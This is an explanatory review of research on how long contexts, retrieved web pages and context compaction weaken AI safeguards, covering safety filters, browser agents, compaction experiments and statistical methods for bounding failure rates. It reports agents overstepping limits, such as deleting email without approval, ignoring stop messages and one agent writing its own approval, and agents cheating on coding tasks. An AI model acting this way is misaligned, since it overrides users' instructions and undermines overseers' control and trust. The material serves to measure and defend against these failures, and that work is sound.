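Filters can avoid dilution even in inputs far longer than *LongGuard*'s. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested filters for cyberattack requests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They surrounded the requests with whole code repositories, aiming for prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Some of the filters were ordinary Gemini models prompted to give a verdict. Others were probes, small classifiers that take the internal activity of the model they protect as input and need very little compute.

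| Filter | Harmful requests missed, short | Harmful requests missed, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, highest average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe, highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The short and long requests were different, so Flash's small improvement means little. The request also appeared only at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, never deep in the middle. Even so, Flash caught most attacks in prompts that defeated Flash Lite, which suggests that the choice of model matters a lot.

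The averaging probe shows dilution in its simplest form. If harmful tokens score *a* on average and ordinary ones score *b*, the probe's overall score is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose *a* is 5, *b* is −1 and the probe raises an alarm when the score is above zero. The harmful text must then make up more than a sixth of the input to trigger the alarm, which a short request among repositories never does. Taking the highest score removes the dilution but, like chunking, risks more false alarms, because a million ordinary tokens give many chances for one. Averaging within short windows worked much better against both dilution and false alarms.

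Developers can also train filters on long texts. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. It caught 96% of the unsafe items in a test of 282 long texts, including RAG prompts, and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it caught only 78%. The developers built this small test themselves and ran no other filter on it, so the results don't show how much training on long texts helped.

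At Google DeepMind, training an attention-based probe on very long texts reduced its misses on long attacks from 88% to 1%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short texts. Kramár and colleagues got similar overall accuracy from window-based probes trained only on short texts. They also combined such a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked only the roughly 8% of requests where the probe was uncertain. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, though the margins of error overlapped.

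## Whether the effect reaches agents that read codebases, inboxes and websites

An agent usually reads a repository or inbox in pieces. It opens a file, lists some emails or loads a web page, decides what to do next, and keeps what it has read in its context. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this working state as the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of actions such as reading a file. After an hour of work, the results can easily make up most of the context, while the user's instructions may be two sentences at the beginning.

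Those two sentences can stay in the context but have less influence on what the model does, or they can disappear when the software compacts the context into a summary. A larger context window would delay compaction, but it could reduce the sentences' influence further.

Gamage's debugging sessions are an example of the first. They peaked at about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' limits, so the software did not need to drop anything. Mistral Large 3 increasingly broke a ban on bullet points but always included a required incident number, so an operator who checked only for the number would have noticed nothing wrong.

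Compaction causes the second, because the software then sends the model only the summary and whatever follows it. The model no longer receives any rule that the summary leaves out, even if the full history is still on disk. Some software compacts well before the window is full, because models tend to perform worse with very long contexts.

### Browser agents

Some of the early evidence that agents refuse less than chatbots came from web browsing. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful browser tasks in areas such as fraud, disinformation and account break-ins. They first made the requests without any trick to get past the models' safeguards. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. GPT-4 Turbo's agent attempted 67%, but the other six agents attempted between 10% and 25%. The increase from chatbot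 to agent was smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1.

These models are now history, and the text on the web pages was probably not the main cause even then. When Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens in front of each chat request, only Gemini 1.5 Pro gave more harmful answers. Giving the chatbots tools, such as one for sending email, made little difference either. (Pan and colleagues later found that tool descriptions did weaken refusal, but in much smaller models.)

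Two other differences could explain part of the gap. The researchers had to reword the requests, so that a chatbot wrote a harmful email while an agent wrote and sent it. The agents also had up to ten steps, and in some logs an agent wrote that it could not help, then went ahead a step or two later. If a model had a 12% chance of going ahead at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of its doing so at least once would be

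1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%

The steps in a real task are not independent, so this overstates the effect. Even so, a model can look far less safe as an agent without becoming more likely to act unsafely at any single step.

A web page can affect an agent only if the agent opens it. Nawal and colleagues checked how often models fetch pages for harmful requests and found rates from 1% to 85%. The prompt told the models to consult the web, so this behavior can't be called unprompted.

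The rates still matter for judging how much harm retrieval adds in practice:

overall rise in harmful answers = share of requests with a fetch × rise when the model fetches

If a fetched page raised the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by 1.6 points for a model that fetched pages for 8% of harmful requests, and by 17 points for one that fetched them for 85%. The actual increases could be larger or smaller, because a model probably fetches pages for the requests it was already more willing to help with.

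### The inbox deletion of February 2026

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab and one of Kumar's co-authors, posted on X that her agent had deleted email against her instructions. The agent, OpenClaw, is open-source software that she ran on a Mac mini at home or work and messaged from her phone. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot. Her later replies appear in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

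The evidence is stronger for some steps of the story than for others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Yue told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval | Her post, which quotes the instruction |
| The same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks | Her posts |
| Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction | Her post, with no public log |
| Compaction lost the instruction | Her explanation, with no public log or summary |
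| The agent deleted email | Her post, and a screenshot of its commands |
| It carried on after she told it to stop | The screenshot, with messages sent from 6:00 to 6:03 pm |

Even the extent of the damage is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds of emails. One command in the screenshot was meant to delete every email from before 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep.

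Yue herself was not sure of the cause. When another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, a secondary account, says she encouraged the agent to be proactive, which contradicts her reply. It also says that nobody has published the session logs, the full prompt or an official analysis, which is correct as far as the public record shows.

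Compaction also can't easily explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, since she had sent them only minutes or seconds earlier. The software may not have passed them to the model while the agent was running commands. The agent's later apology for breaking her rule isn't evidence about the cause, because a model can apologise for almost any mistake a user points out.

The case shows that an agent can break a rule to ask before acting, and do real harm, outside the laboratory even when a specialist is in charge. A single incident can't show how often this happens or, without the logs, whether compaction was responsible.

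### Rerunning the inbox case

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Yue's explanation. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, a mailbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and told it to suggest deletions but wait for approval before making any. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary and sent a short message such as "Keep going." No message approved a deletion, but the original instruction was the only safeguard against one.

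The agent deleted no email before compaction. Afterwards it did so in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary still contained the rule in 25 of the 100, and only two of the sessions with deletions were among them. The overall rate is therefore a weighted average:

violation rate = (share of summaries without the rule × rate without it) + (share with the rule × rate with it)

30% = (0.75 × 37%) + (0.25 × 8%)

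The agent was more than four times as likely to delete email when the summary lacked the rule. But the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, so the 8% is based on five summaries. There were no violations in the 20 runs before compaction, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions, so the missing rule was not the only problem. In one session, the agent generated its own statement of approval. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summaries may have contributed to this by changing the task. In the example the paper prints, a request to *suggest* deletions had become an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails.

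### Is it the missing rule or the long text?

Chen (2026) tried to separate the two in *Governance Decay*. Seven models worked through nine kinds of office task, each with a rule such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule.

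For GLM-5.1, Chen then changed one thing at a time:

| What GLM-5.1 had in its context | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| The full history of 5,900 tokens, with the rule | 0% |
| A summary without the rule | 60% |
| The same summary with the rule put back | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. It doesn't rule out a separate effect of length in long sessions, since 5,900 tokens is a small amount of text for an agent.

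The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction in the main test, where it used its own summaries, but it broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5.1's own summaries had kept the rule more often. A company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore weaken its agent's safeguards without changing the agent.

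Compaction mostly affected rules that models would not follow on their own. Violations of company rules about spending limits, languages or email recipients rose by 50 percentage points. Violations involving actions that safety training already discourages, such as disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logs, rose by 6 points. Summarizing the context can omit a written rule without removing what the model learned in training. Compaction is therefore a different problem from the weakened refusals in the retrieval experiments, and it threatens refusals of serious harm less than it threatens the rules of a particular company or user.

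The rule's location also mattered. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which agent software usually does not compact. They rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Yue's instruction appears to have been an ordinary user message, the least protected of these locations.

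Chen used very short summaries, which are more likely to omit the rule. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

### How ordinary text crowds out a rule

Compaction leaves less room for each detail as an agent's history grows, because summaries hardly get longer when there is more to summarise. In one setup that Wang and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 530 tokens to summarise 10,000 tokens of agent history and about 630 to summarise 100,000. In the same setup, a rule from the first message survived in 59% of cases at 50,000 tokens and in 36% at 100,000. The extra text can have this effect even if it is unrelated to the rule and wasn't written to manipulate the model.

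Summaries kept rules near the end more often. At 100,000 tokens, the summary kept 80% of the rules in the last user message before compaction. Users tend to state their rules at the beginning, where the summary was least likely to keep them. Calling a rule important, or making clear that it applied to the whole session, helped somewhat.

Across the controlled tests, only 17% of rules survived on average. That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary use. The rules included writing every number as a word, and the researchers inserted them into long conversations, many made by joining shorter ones on similar topics. A summariser could reasonably treat such a rule as left over from an earlier task.

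Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 44 real coding sessions instead. The summaries kept 81% of the 269 requirements that users had stated, but some kinds fared much worse than others:

| What the user had specified | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What it should leave alone | 36.8% |

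An agent can often infer a missing feature request from the half-finished code on disk, but it can't infer an instruction to leave a file alone, because that file looks like any other. So the summaries tended to lose the rules that limit what an agent does. The exact rates depend on the judge, since the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19% when a second language model judged it.

Salle and colleagues also ran newer models on long programming tasks that required agents to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Three rules against cheating prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and writing a program that merely wraps the original. The models were explicitly asked to include in their summaries any constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

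The average number of missing rules grew with repeated compaction, from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. Each new summary builds on the last, so a dropped rule rarely comes back. But part of the increase may reflect differences between the models. The two OpenAI models lost more rules than Claude and compacted more often in some settings, so they may account for more of the later summaries.

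This was hard to detect from task scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the scores hardly changed whether the software compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. A developer who judged compaction by the quality of the finished program would conclude that it worked well.

### Does a lost rule lead to a broken one?

Omitting a constraint from a summary sometimes makes little difference to whether a model follows it. Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, along with the sessions in which coding agents dealt with them. No summariser kept more than 29% of the constraints. Yet when a model working from the summaries had to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant option, it complied 80–86% of the time, compared with 93–98% when the constraint was restated. The loss was 8 to 17 points, depending on the summariser. It was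 probably this small because many of the constraints describe what a competent programmer would do anyway.

In the programming tasks, lost rules can't explain why agents began to cheat. Salle and colleagues found that cheating started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. Cheating may even cause rules to be lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary.

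The simplest remedy is to keep rules separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect lasting instructions from the user's messages and attach the list after each compaction. This kept more than 90% of the rules and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Chen reinserted the rule after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and recorded no violations in the main test. But the 13 sessions with deletions in the inbox experiment show that an agent can still break a rule it has just received. Software that blocks deletions until the user approves them would not depend on the model's compliance.

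### Summaries of web pages

A summary that drops a prohibition may still keep the subject of the text, and in the experiments with web pages it was the subject that weakened refusal. Nawal and colleagues replaced each page with a 400-word factual summary and repeated their test on six open models. The share of harmful answers was 22% without a page, 47% with the full page and 39% with the summary, so summarizing removed only about a third of the increase. Results varied widely by model. Summarizing eliminated the increase in Llama-3.1-8B but made it slightly larger in Phi-4-mini.

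If the same holds for an agent's own history, compaction could remove the user's rules but keep the on-topic material that makes some models more willing to help. No one seems to have tested the two effects together.

### Compression into vectors

"Context compression" can also refer to a method in which an encoder turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) that the model receives in place of the words. The vectors are meant to preserve the whole meaning of the text, but people can't read them. Widely used coding agents mostly rely on written summaries instead.

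Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested four combinations of model and encoder. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models refused:

| Model | Ordinary text | Compressed into vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 63% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.3 | 21% | 9% |

They argue that the encoder is trained to let a model reconstruct the text, and that this training does not push it to preserve whatever triggers a refusal. Measurements inside two of the models support this. Harmful requests in ordinary text produced strong activity along the refusal direction, but the activity largely vanished when the same requests were encoded as vectors. Adding a correction to the vectors restored many of the refusals, so the models had not lost the ability to refuse.

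The experiment is weak evidence about retrieved documents, because Nguyen and Lin compressed the user's entire request. Systems that use this method normally compress only the documents and leave the request as text. The researchers also counted refusals, not harmful answers, so some of the drop in refusals may come from confused or harmless replies.

### Codebases

No published study appears to have varied the size of an ordinary repository while keeping the harmful request, the agent and its instructions the same. In the closest experiments, Kramár and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with whole repositories, but they tested safety filters rather than agents. The study that padded AgentHarm tasks used random tokens, fiction and other prose. Salle and colleagues examined which instructions survive compaction in coding sessions, not whether a large amount of code makes a model more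 willing to help with harm. It is therefore unknown whether 400,000 tokens of harmless source code would weaken an agent's refusals or make it less honest about work it could not complete.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the characters that models adopt, offers some indirect evidence. It compared three open models' internal activity as they played many different roles, from analyst to ghost. The roles differed mainly along a single direction in that activity, with the models' usual assistant character near one end. Pushing the activity towards that end made the models give fewer harmful answers when prompts asked them to play a harmful character, so the direction has some bearing on safety.

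The researchers then followed conversations of up to 15 turns between each model and another model acting as the user. The models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next response fell along the direction. This suggests that the latest message matters more than the conversation's length, although that message also reflects what came before.

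That is mildly reassuring for coding assistants, but 15 turns of conversation about code are very different from a repository that fills the context window. *The Assistant Axis* did not test repositories. A model can also lose track of a rule while staying in character.

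## How to measure the effect and keep it within a stated limit

Many of the disagreements come from experiments that changed two or three things at once. A larger experiment could settle several of them by giving a model the same harmful requests under every combination of the suspected causes. No published study appears to have done this. Indira Saravanan and Fraser come closest, because their four conditions separate the documents' subject from whether they contain the answer. They did not vary the amount of text independently, and they did not vary its position or how it reached the model.

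### An experiment that would separate the views

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen factors. A reasonable version would use these:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | 1,000, 16,000 or 128,000 tokens |
| Content | Unrelated; on-topic without the answer; on-topic with the answer |
| Position | Before the request; after it |
| Delivery | Pasted into the prompt; fetched by the model |

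That makes 36 combinations, plus a baseline with no text. Every condition, including the baseline, needs the same instruction and the same list of tools. The instruction could tell the model to use any text in the prompt along with its own knowledge, which would work even when there is no text. This would supply the comparison missing from the study by An and colleagues, who changed the instruction when they added documents. It would also keep models from declining a request just because the instruction limits them to documents about gardening.

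Three comparisons would then do most of the work:

| Change | If any text weakens refusal | If topic does | If length does |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no text to 1,000 unrelated tokens | Large rise in harm | Little change | Little change |
| From unrelated to on-topic text of the same length | Little change | Large rise | Little change |
| From 1,000 to 128,000 unrelated tokens | Little change | Little change | Large rise |

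A sceptic would expect small changes in all three rows for strong models, after allowing for judges' errors and for any loss of ability.

A 16,000-token text on a harmful subject is longer than a short page and also contains more material on the subject, so testing the effect of length requires two long versions. One could stay on the subject throughout, and the other could have 1,000 on-topic tokens and unrelated text for the rest. If only the first caused more harm than a short on-topic page, the cause would be the extra on-topic material rather than the length.

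Position matters more than it might seem. When Nawal and colleagues pasted a page into the prompt, they put it before the harmful request. When the model fetched the page in the same turn, the page necessarily arrived after the request. Their average harm scores for relevant pages fit into a grid with one empty cell:

| | Page before the request | Page after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted | 2.47 | Not tested |
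| Fetched by the model | 2.44 | 2.66 |

When the page came before the request, who put it there made almost no difference. The extra harm that Nawal and colleagues attribute to "commitment bias" could therefore come from the page's position. Pasting the page after the request would help settle this. A score near 2.66 would suggest that the extra harm comes from position, and a score near 2.47 that it comes from fetching.

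### What to score

For each harmful request, the tester should record whether the answer conveyed harmful content, whether the model refused because of the harm, and whether it abstained because it lacked information. Some replies will fit none of these categories.

The tester should also put harmless questions to the model in every condition. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used 1,000 questions from MIRAGE, a test of how well models use retrieved text. The five models they tested got 82–92% right when given the document with the answer, but only 20–33% when given distracting passages and a limited amount of useful text. A test that placed harmful answers among distracting passages would probably make all five look much safer, but only because they used the text less well.

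Suppose that longer text cuts harmful answers from 20% to 12% of requests and accuracy on harmless questions from 80% to 30%. The ratio of harmful answers to accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The model gives fewer harmful answers, but it is probably more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Comparing each request with itself

Harmful requests differ greatly in how likely a model is to refuse them, so the tester should run each one with and without the added text. Let *b* be the number of requests that the model answers safely without the text but unsafely with it, and *c* the number that go the other way. Over *n* requests,

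change in the unsafe rate = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Requests with the same outcome both times add nothing to the measured difference. For graded scores, Nawal and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls. They saved a copy of each page beforehand so that the model read the same text however it arrived.

Several pages tested with one request don't count as several independent requests. If each request appears with *m* pages and the results for one request have a correlation of ρ, a rough correction is

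effective number = total cases / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The 1,405 pages in *HarmURLBench* cover 320 requests, or about 4.4 pages per request. If results for the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the pages would provide about as much information as 520 independent cases. Nawal and colleagues accounted for this correlation in their confidence intervals by resampling whole requests instead of single answers.

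Some answers also change by chance. Running the baseline twice would show how often that happens without any added text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their benchmark once and warn that another run might give different results.

### How many requests a test needs

If the two conditions use different requests, the usual approximation for the number needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

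Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the unsafe rates without and with the text. The value 1.96 gives a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The first three rows below use rates that An and colleagues measured:

| Rise in unsafe answers | Requests per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.3% to 9.2% (Llama-3-8B) | about 90 |
| 3.6% to 12.8% (GPT-4o) | about 140 |
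| 0.3% to 1.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | about 2,100 |
| 0.3% to 0.7% | about 4,900 |

The 346 requests that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used are plenty for the small open models they tested. For a model that starts at 0.3%, however, that many requests is only enough to reliably detect a rise to about 3% or more. A finding of no significant change in a strong model may just mean the test was too small.

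Using the same requests in both conditions can reduce the number needed. If the text never made an answer safer, about 2,000 requests would be enough to detect the rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. About eight answers would be expected to become unsafe, and an exact test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction. Without a real effect, the chance of six changes all going the same way is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. If the answers with and without the text were independent, the number of requests needed would go back up to about 4,900.

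Testing the 36 combinations with 4,900 requests each would take about 176,000 runs per model. It makes more sense to look for large effects with a few hundred requests and save the large samples for comparisons that affect a decision.

### When a test finds no failures

A test with no unsafe answers still leaves room for a low failure rate. The 95% upper limit is the highest rate *u* at which a clean result would have at least a 5% chance:

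(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *u* ≈ 3 / *n*

If none of 3,000 requests produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. With three failures, it would be about 0.26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave only safe answers to the 100 openly harmful requests that Fu and colleagues hid in books, but at each length this result rules out only failure rates above about 3%.

If a test with retrieved text finds no unsafe answers, it also limits how much the text could have raised the unsafe-answer rate, because the increase can't be larger than the rate with the text. But the limit has to account for unsafe answers the judge misses. If the judge misses a fifth of them, a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.125%. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test.

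### Choosing a setting that meets a target

A company often has a safeguard it can make stricter or looser, such as a filter that blocks answers above a certain risk score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to choose the setting so that the average failure rate on new cases stays below a target. In this example it works as follows:

1. The company collects *n* calibration cases, each a request with the documents that its system would retrieve.
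2. It runs the system at each setting and counts the failures, meaning unsafe answers that get past the filter.
3. It chooses the least strict setting for which

(failures + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

With 2,000 cases and a target of 1%, the rule allows 19 failures. Suppose that the filter gives these results:

| Block answers with a risk score above | Failures | (failures + 1) / 2,001 | Meets the target |
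|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64 | 3.25% | No |
| 0.7 | 31 | 1.60% | No |
| 0.5 | 19 | 1.00% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.45% | Yes |

The company would choose 0.5. The stricter setting also qualifies, but would block more harmless answers.

The added 1 stands for the next case, which the rule counts as a failure. If the company knew the result of that case, it could choose a setting at which at most 1% of all 2,001 cases failed, and the new case would be no more likely than any other to be among the failures. Since the company doesn't know the result, it assumes a failure, which can only make the setting stricter. Even with no failures the formula gives 1 / (*n* + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 cases and a 0.1% target at least 999.

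The choice of cases determines what the 1% refers to. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, a company that calibrates on all its traffic could meet a 1% target while answering every harmful request. The company should calibrate on harmful requests separately. To limit the increase in unsafe answers caused by retrieval, it could count a failure only when the answer is unsafe with the retrieved documents and safe without them.

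The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, it is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. If many companies each drew 2,000 cases and set a threshold this way, their true failure rates would average about 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. Almost half would end up above 1%, and nearly one in five above 1.2%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) likewise notes that later test results can exceed the target without contradicting the guarantee. A company that wants 95% confidence that its own rate is below 1% should allow at most 12 failures in 2,000 and fix the setting before looking at the results.

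### When a stricter setting does not reduce harm

The rule assumes that making the setting stricter never turns a success into a failure. A threshold on a fixed filter meets this condition, because lowering it only blocks more answers. The number of retrieved documents may not, since a model could answer a request safely with five documents and unsafely with one. Safety prompts don't reliably meet it either. On one of Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini refused less often with the safety prompt than without it.

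Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the failure rate can come close to its maximum, whatever the target. They fix this by counting a case as a failure at a given setting if it fails there or at any stricter setting. This restores the guarantee but can make the chosen setting needlessly strict. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this method with a milder correction that adjusts the average failure rate instead of each case. The milder correction leads to less needless strictness, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of cases grows.

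### When the documents or users change

Conformal risk control also assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent cases from an unchanging source meet this condition. The condition fails when a company adds documents, replaces its retriever, updates the model or attracts users who ask different things. It also fails when someone keeps rewording a request until one version works.

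*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the expected failure rate can exceed the target by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If new documents affect 5% of requests and leave the rest unchanged, the distance is at most 0.05, so with a 1% target the expected failure rate could be as high as 6%.

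When only the mix of requests has changed, a company can give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the weights are right. Reweighting can't help with a kind of document that never appeared in the calibration set.

Tests on other tasks show that an old setting can fail when the data changes. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, chose settings on one set of questions or extraction tasks and applied them to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't fix this at any of the seven speeds Kotte tried. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), changing the order of mathematics problems made the standard method miss its target in some tests. With a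 5% target, it missed in all ten runs under two of the orderings, with error rates of 5.4% and 14.6%. A method designed to stay valid throughout a changing stream had no violations.

Kotte also works out how often a system must abstain to keep its error rate among the answers it does give below a target α. If the model's overall error rate is μ, and μ is above the target, the minimum is

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

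Five open models averaged 44% errors on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. To reduce the error rate among the remaining answers to 10%, even a perfect filter would have to withhold 38% of all answers. Withholding answers is the goal for harmful requests, but withholding honest answers to ordinary questions makes a model less useful. Abstention training can help a model choose which answers to withhold, but it can't lower the 38% minimum unless the model also gets more questions right.

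### Certificates for retrieval systems

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applies related methods to retrieval. For each combination of settings, such as the number of retrieved examples, it calculates an upper limit on the average risk that holds with a chosen confidence, 90% in the paper's tests. It checks each combination separately, so the method works even if adding examples sometimes raises the risk and sometimes lowers it. When there are no failures, its formula reduces to the same upper limit as before, roughly 3 / *n* at 95% confidence.

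Kang and colleagues conclude that retrieval provably lowers risk, which seems to contradict much of the evidence on refusal. But their experiments defined risk as 1 minus ROUGE-L, where ROUGE-L measures how closely the output's wording matches a reference text. An answer that closely matched a harmful reference would therefore count as low risk. They tested Llama-2-7B on tasks such as writing email subject lines, and the retrieved text served as worked examples. The proof covers a greatly simplified model with one layer, in which each example is one token.

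The method accepts any measure of risk between 0 and 1, so a company could use harm instead. When the system generates several candidate answers, Kang and colleagues count only the risk of the best one. That makes little sense for harm if a user might see any of them, so the company would have to change this part of the method.

C-RAG can also allow for a shift in the distribution of cases, measured by Hellinger distance, where 0 means that two distributions are identical and 1 means that they don't overlap. When failures are rare, this allowance can raise the limit to several times the observed rate. With an observed rate of 1%, and ignoring sampling error, the formula gives a limit of nearly 6% at a distance of 0.1 and about 14% at 0.2. Kang and colleagues could calculate the distance because they created their shifts by reweighting existing cases, but a company that has just added 10,000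 documents would have to guess it.

Later work extends the idea to agents. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply the rule to whole runs, because an agent can retrieve the wrong document or misuse a tool and still produce an acceptable final answer. They split the failure rate among accepted runs into two parts:

total failures = failures visible in the final answer + failures visible only in earlier steps

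A check on the final answer controls only the first part. Their method gives each step a risk score *S*ⱼ and combines the scores as

1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂)…(1 − *S*ₜ)

If each of five steps scores 0.05, the run scores about 0.23. The system then accepts the run or intervenes, for example by retrieving again or asking a person. The experiments covered simulated agents and question answering with retrieval. Checking whole runs kept the failure rate below the target, while checking only the final answer could miss failures.

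This would suit an agent that deletes the wrong emails and then writes a polite report. But the company would need to label failures at every step of its calibration runs, and those runs must still resemble future ones. Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past runs similar to the current one and report the effective number of runs after weighting. If 2,000 runs shrank to an effective 200, they would provide about as much evidence as a sample of 200, in which the 1% rule allows a single failure. The failures they studied were mostly unsupported or wrong answers, so no one has yet demonstrated a certified limit on harmful answers with retrieved text.

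### Changing what the model reads

A certificate can show that a safeguard works well enough, but something still has to reduce the harm. Nawal and colleagues tested several common changes to the retrieval pipeline. These are the shares of answers scoring at least 3 on their five-point harm scale:

| Intervention | No page | Full page | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page replaced by a 400-word summary | 22.2% | 46.9% | 38.9% |
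| Page replaced by its five most relevant chunks | 22.2% | 46.9% | 45.4% |
| Page fetched one turn before the request | 24.6% | 46.4% | 38.1% |
| Filter on the model's answers | 24.6% | 46.4% | 5.1% |
| Earlier fetching and the answer filter | 24.6% | 46.4% | 4.3% |

The first two rows cover six open models, and the others cover eight. Only the rows with the answer filter show a lower rate than the one without a page.

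Chunking removed 1.5 of the 24.7 points that the full page had added. The software chose chunks by their relevance to the harmful request, so it tended to keep the text most likely to weaken refusal. Results varied by model. The rate fell from 58.3% to 46.6% for Qwen2.5-14B but rose from 41.7% to 50.0% for Granite-3.1-8B.

Filtering pages before the model reads them also looks weak. Llama Guard 3 flagged 39.4% of the most enabling pages and 18.8% of those that opposed the harmful behaviour. Nawal and colleagues didn't measure harm after removing the flagged pages. As a rough estimate, the filter would prevent about 27% of the rise in harm if the flagged pages caused as much harm as others with the same stance and removing a page brought harm back to the baseline. The flag rates also depend on how the filter receives the page, since the same filter flagged 53.7% of the most enabling pages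 in another test.

### Filtering requests and answers

The filter on answers worked far better. It cut the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% when the model had fetched a page, below the 24.6% for an unfiltered model without one. The filter also lowered the rate without a page to 3.6%, so a company that already filters answers would still see its rate rise from there to 5.1% when it switched on retrieval.

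This filter let through 11% of harmful answers when the model had fetched a page (5.1 out of 46.4) and 15% when it had not. More harmful answers still reached the user after a fetch because the model wrote many more of them.

The filter's drawbacks are harder to judge. It raised more false alarms when the model had fetched a page, but all of them were on responses to harmful requests. Blocking a crime-prevention tip sent to someone who had asked for help with a crime does little harm, and the test doesn't show how many ordinary users would lose a useful answer.

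Nawal and colleagues also gave Llama Guard 3 the request and the page together. It stopped 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless trivia questions paired with their pages. They present this as a defence that takes account of the content, but the filter caught 97.1% of harmful requests when given the request alone. Adding the page made it miss more, as She and colleagues found with Wikipedia passages.

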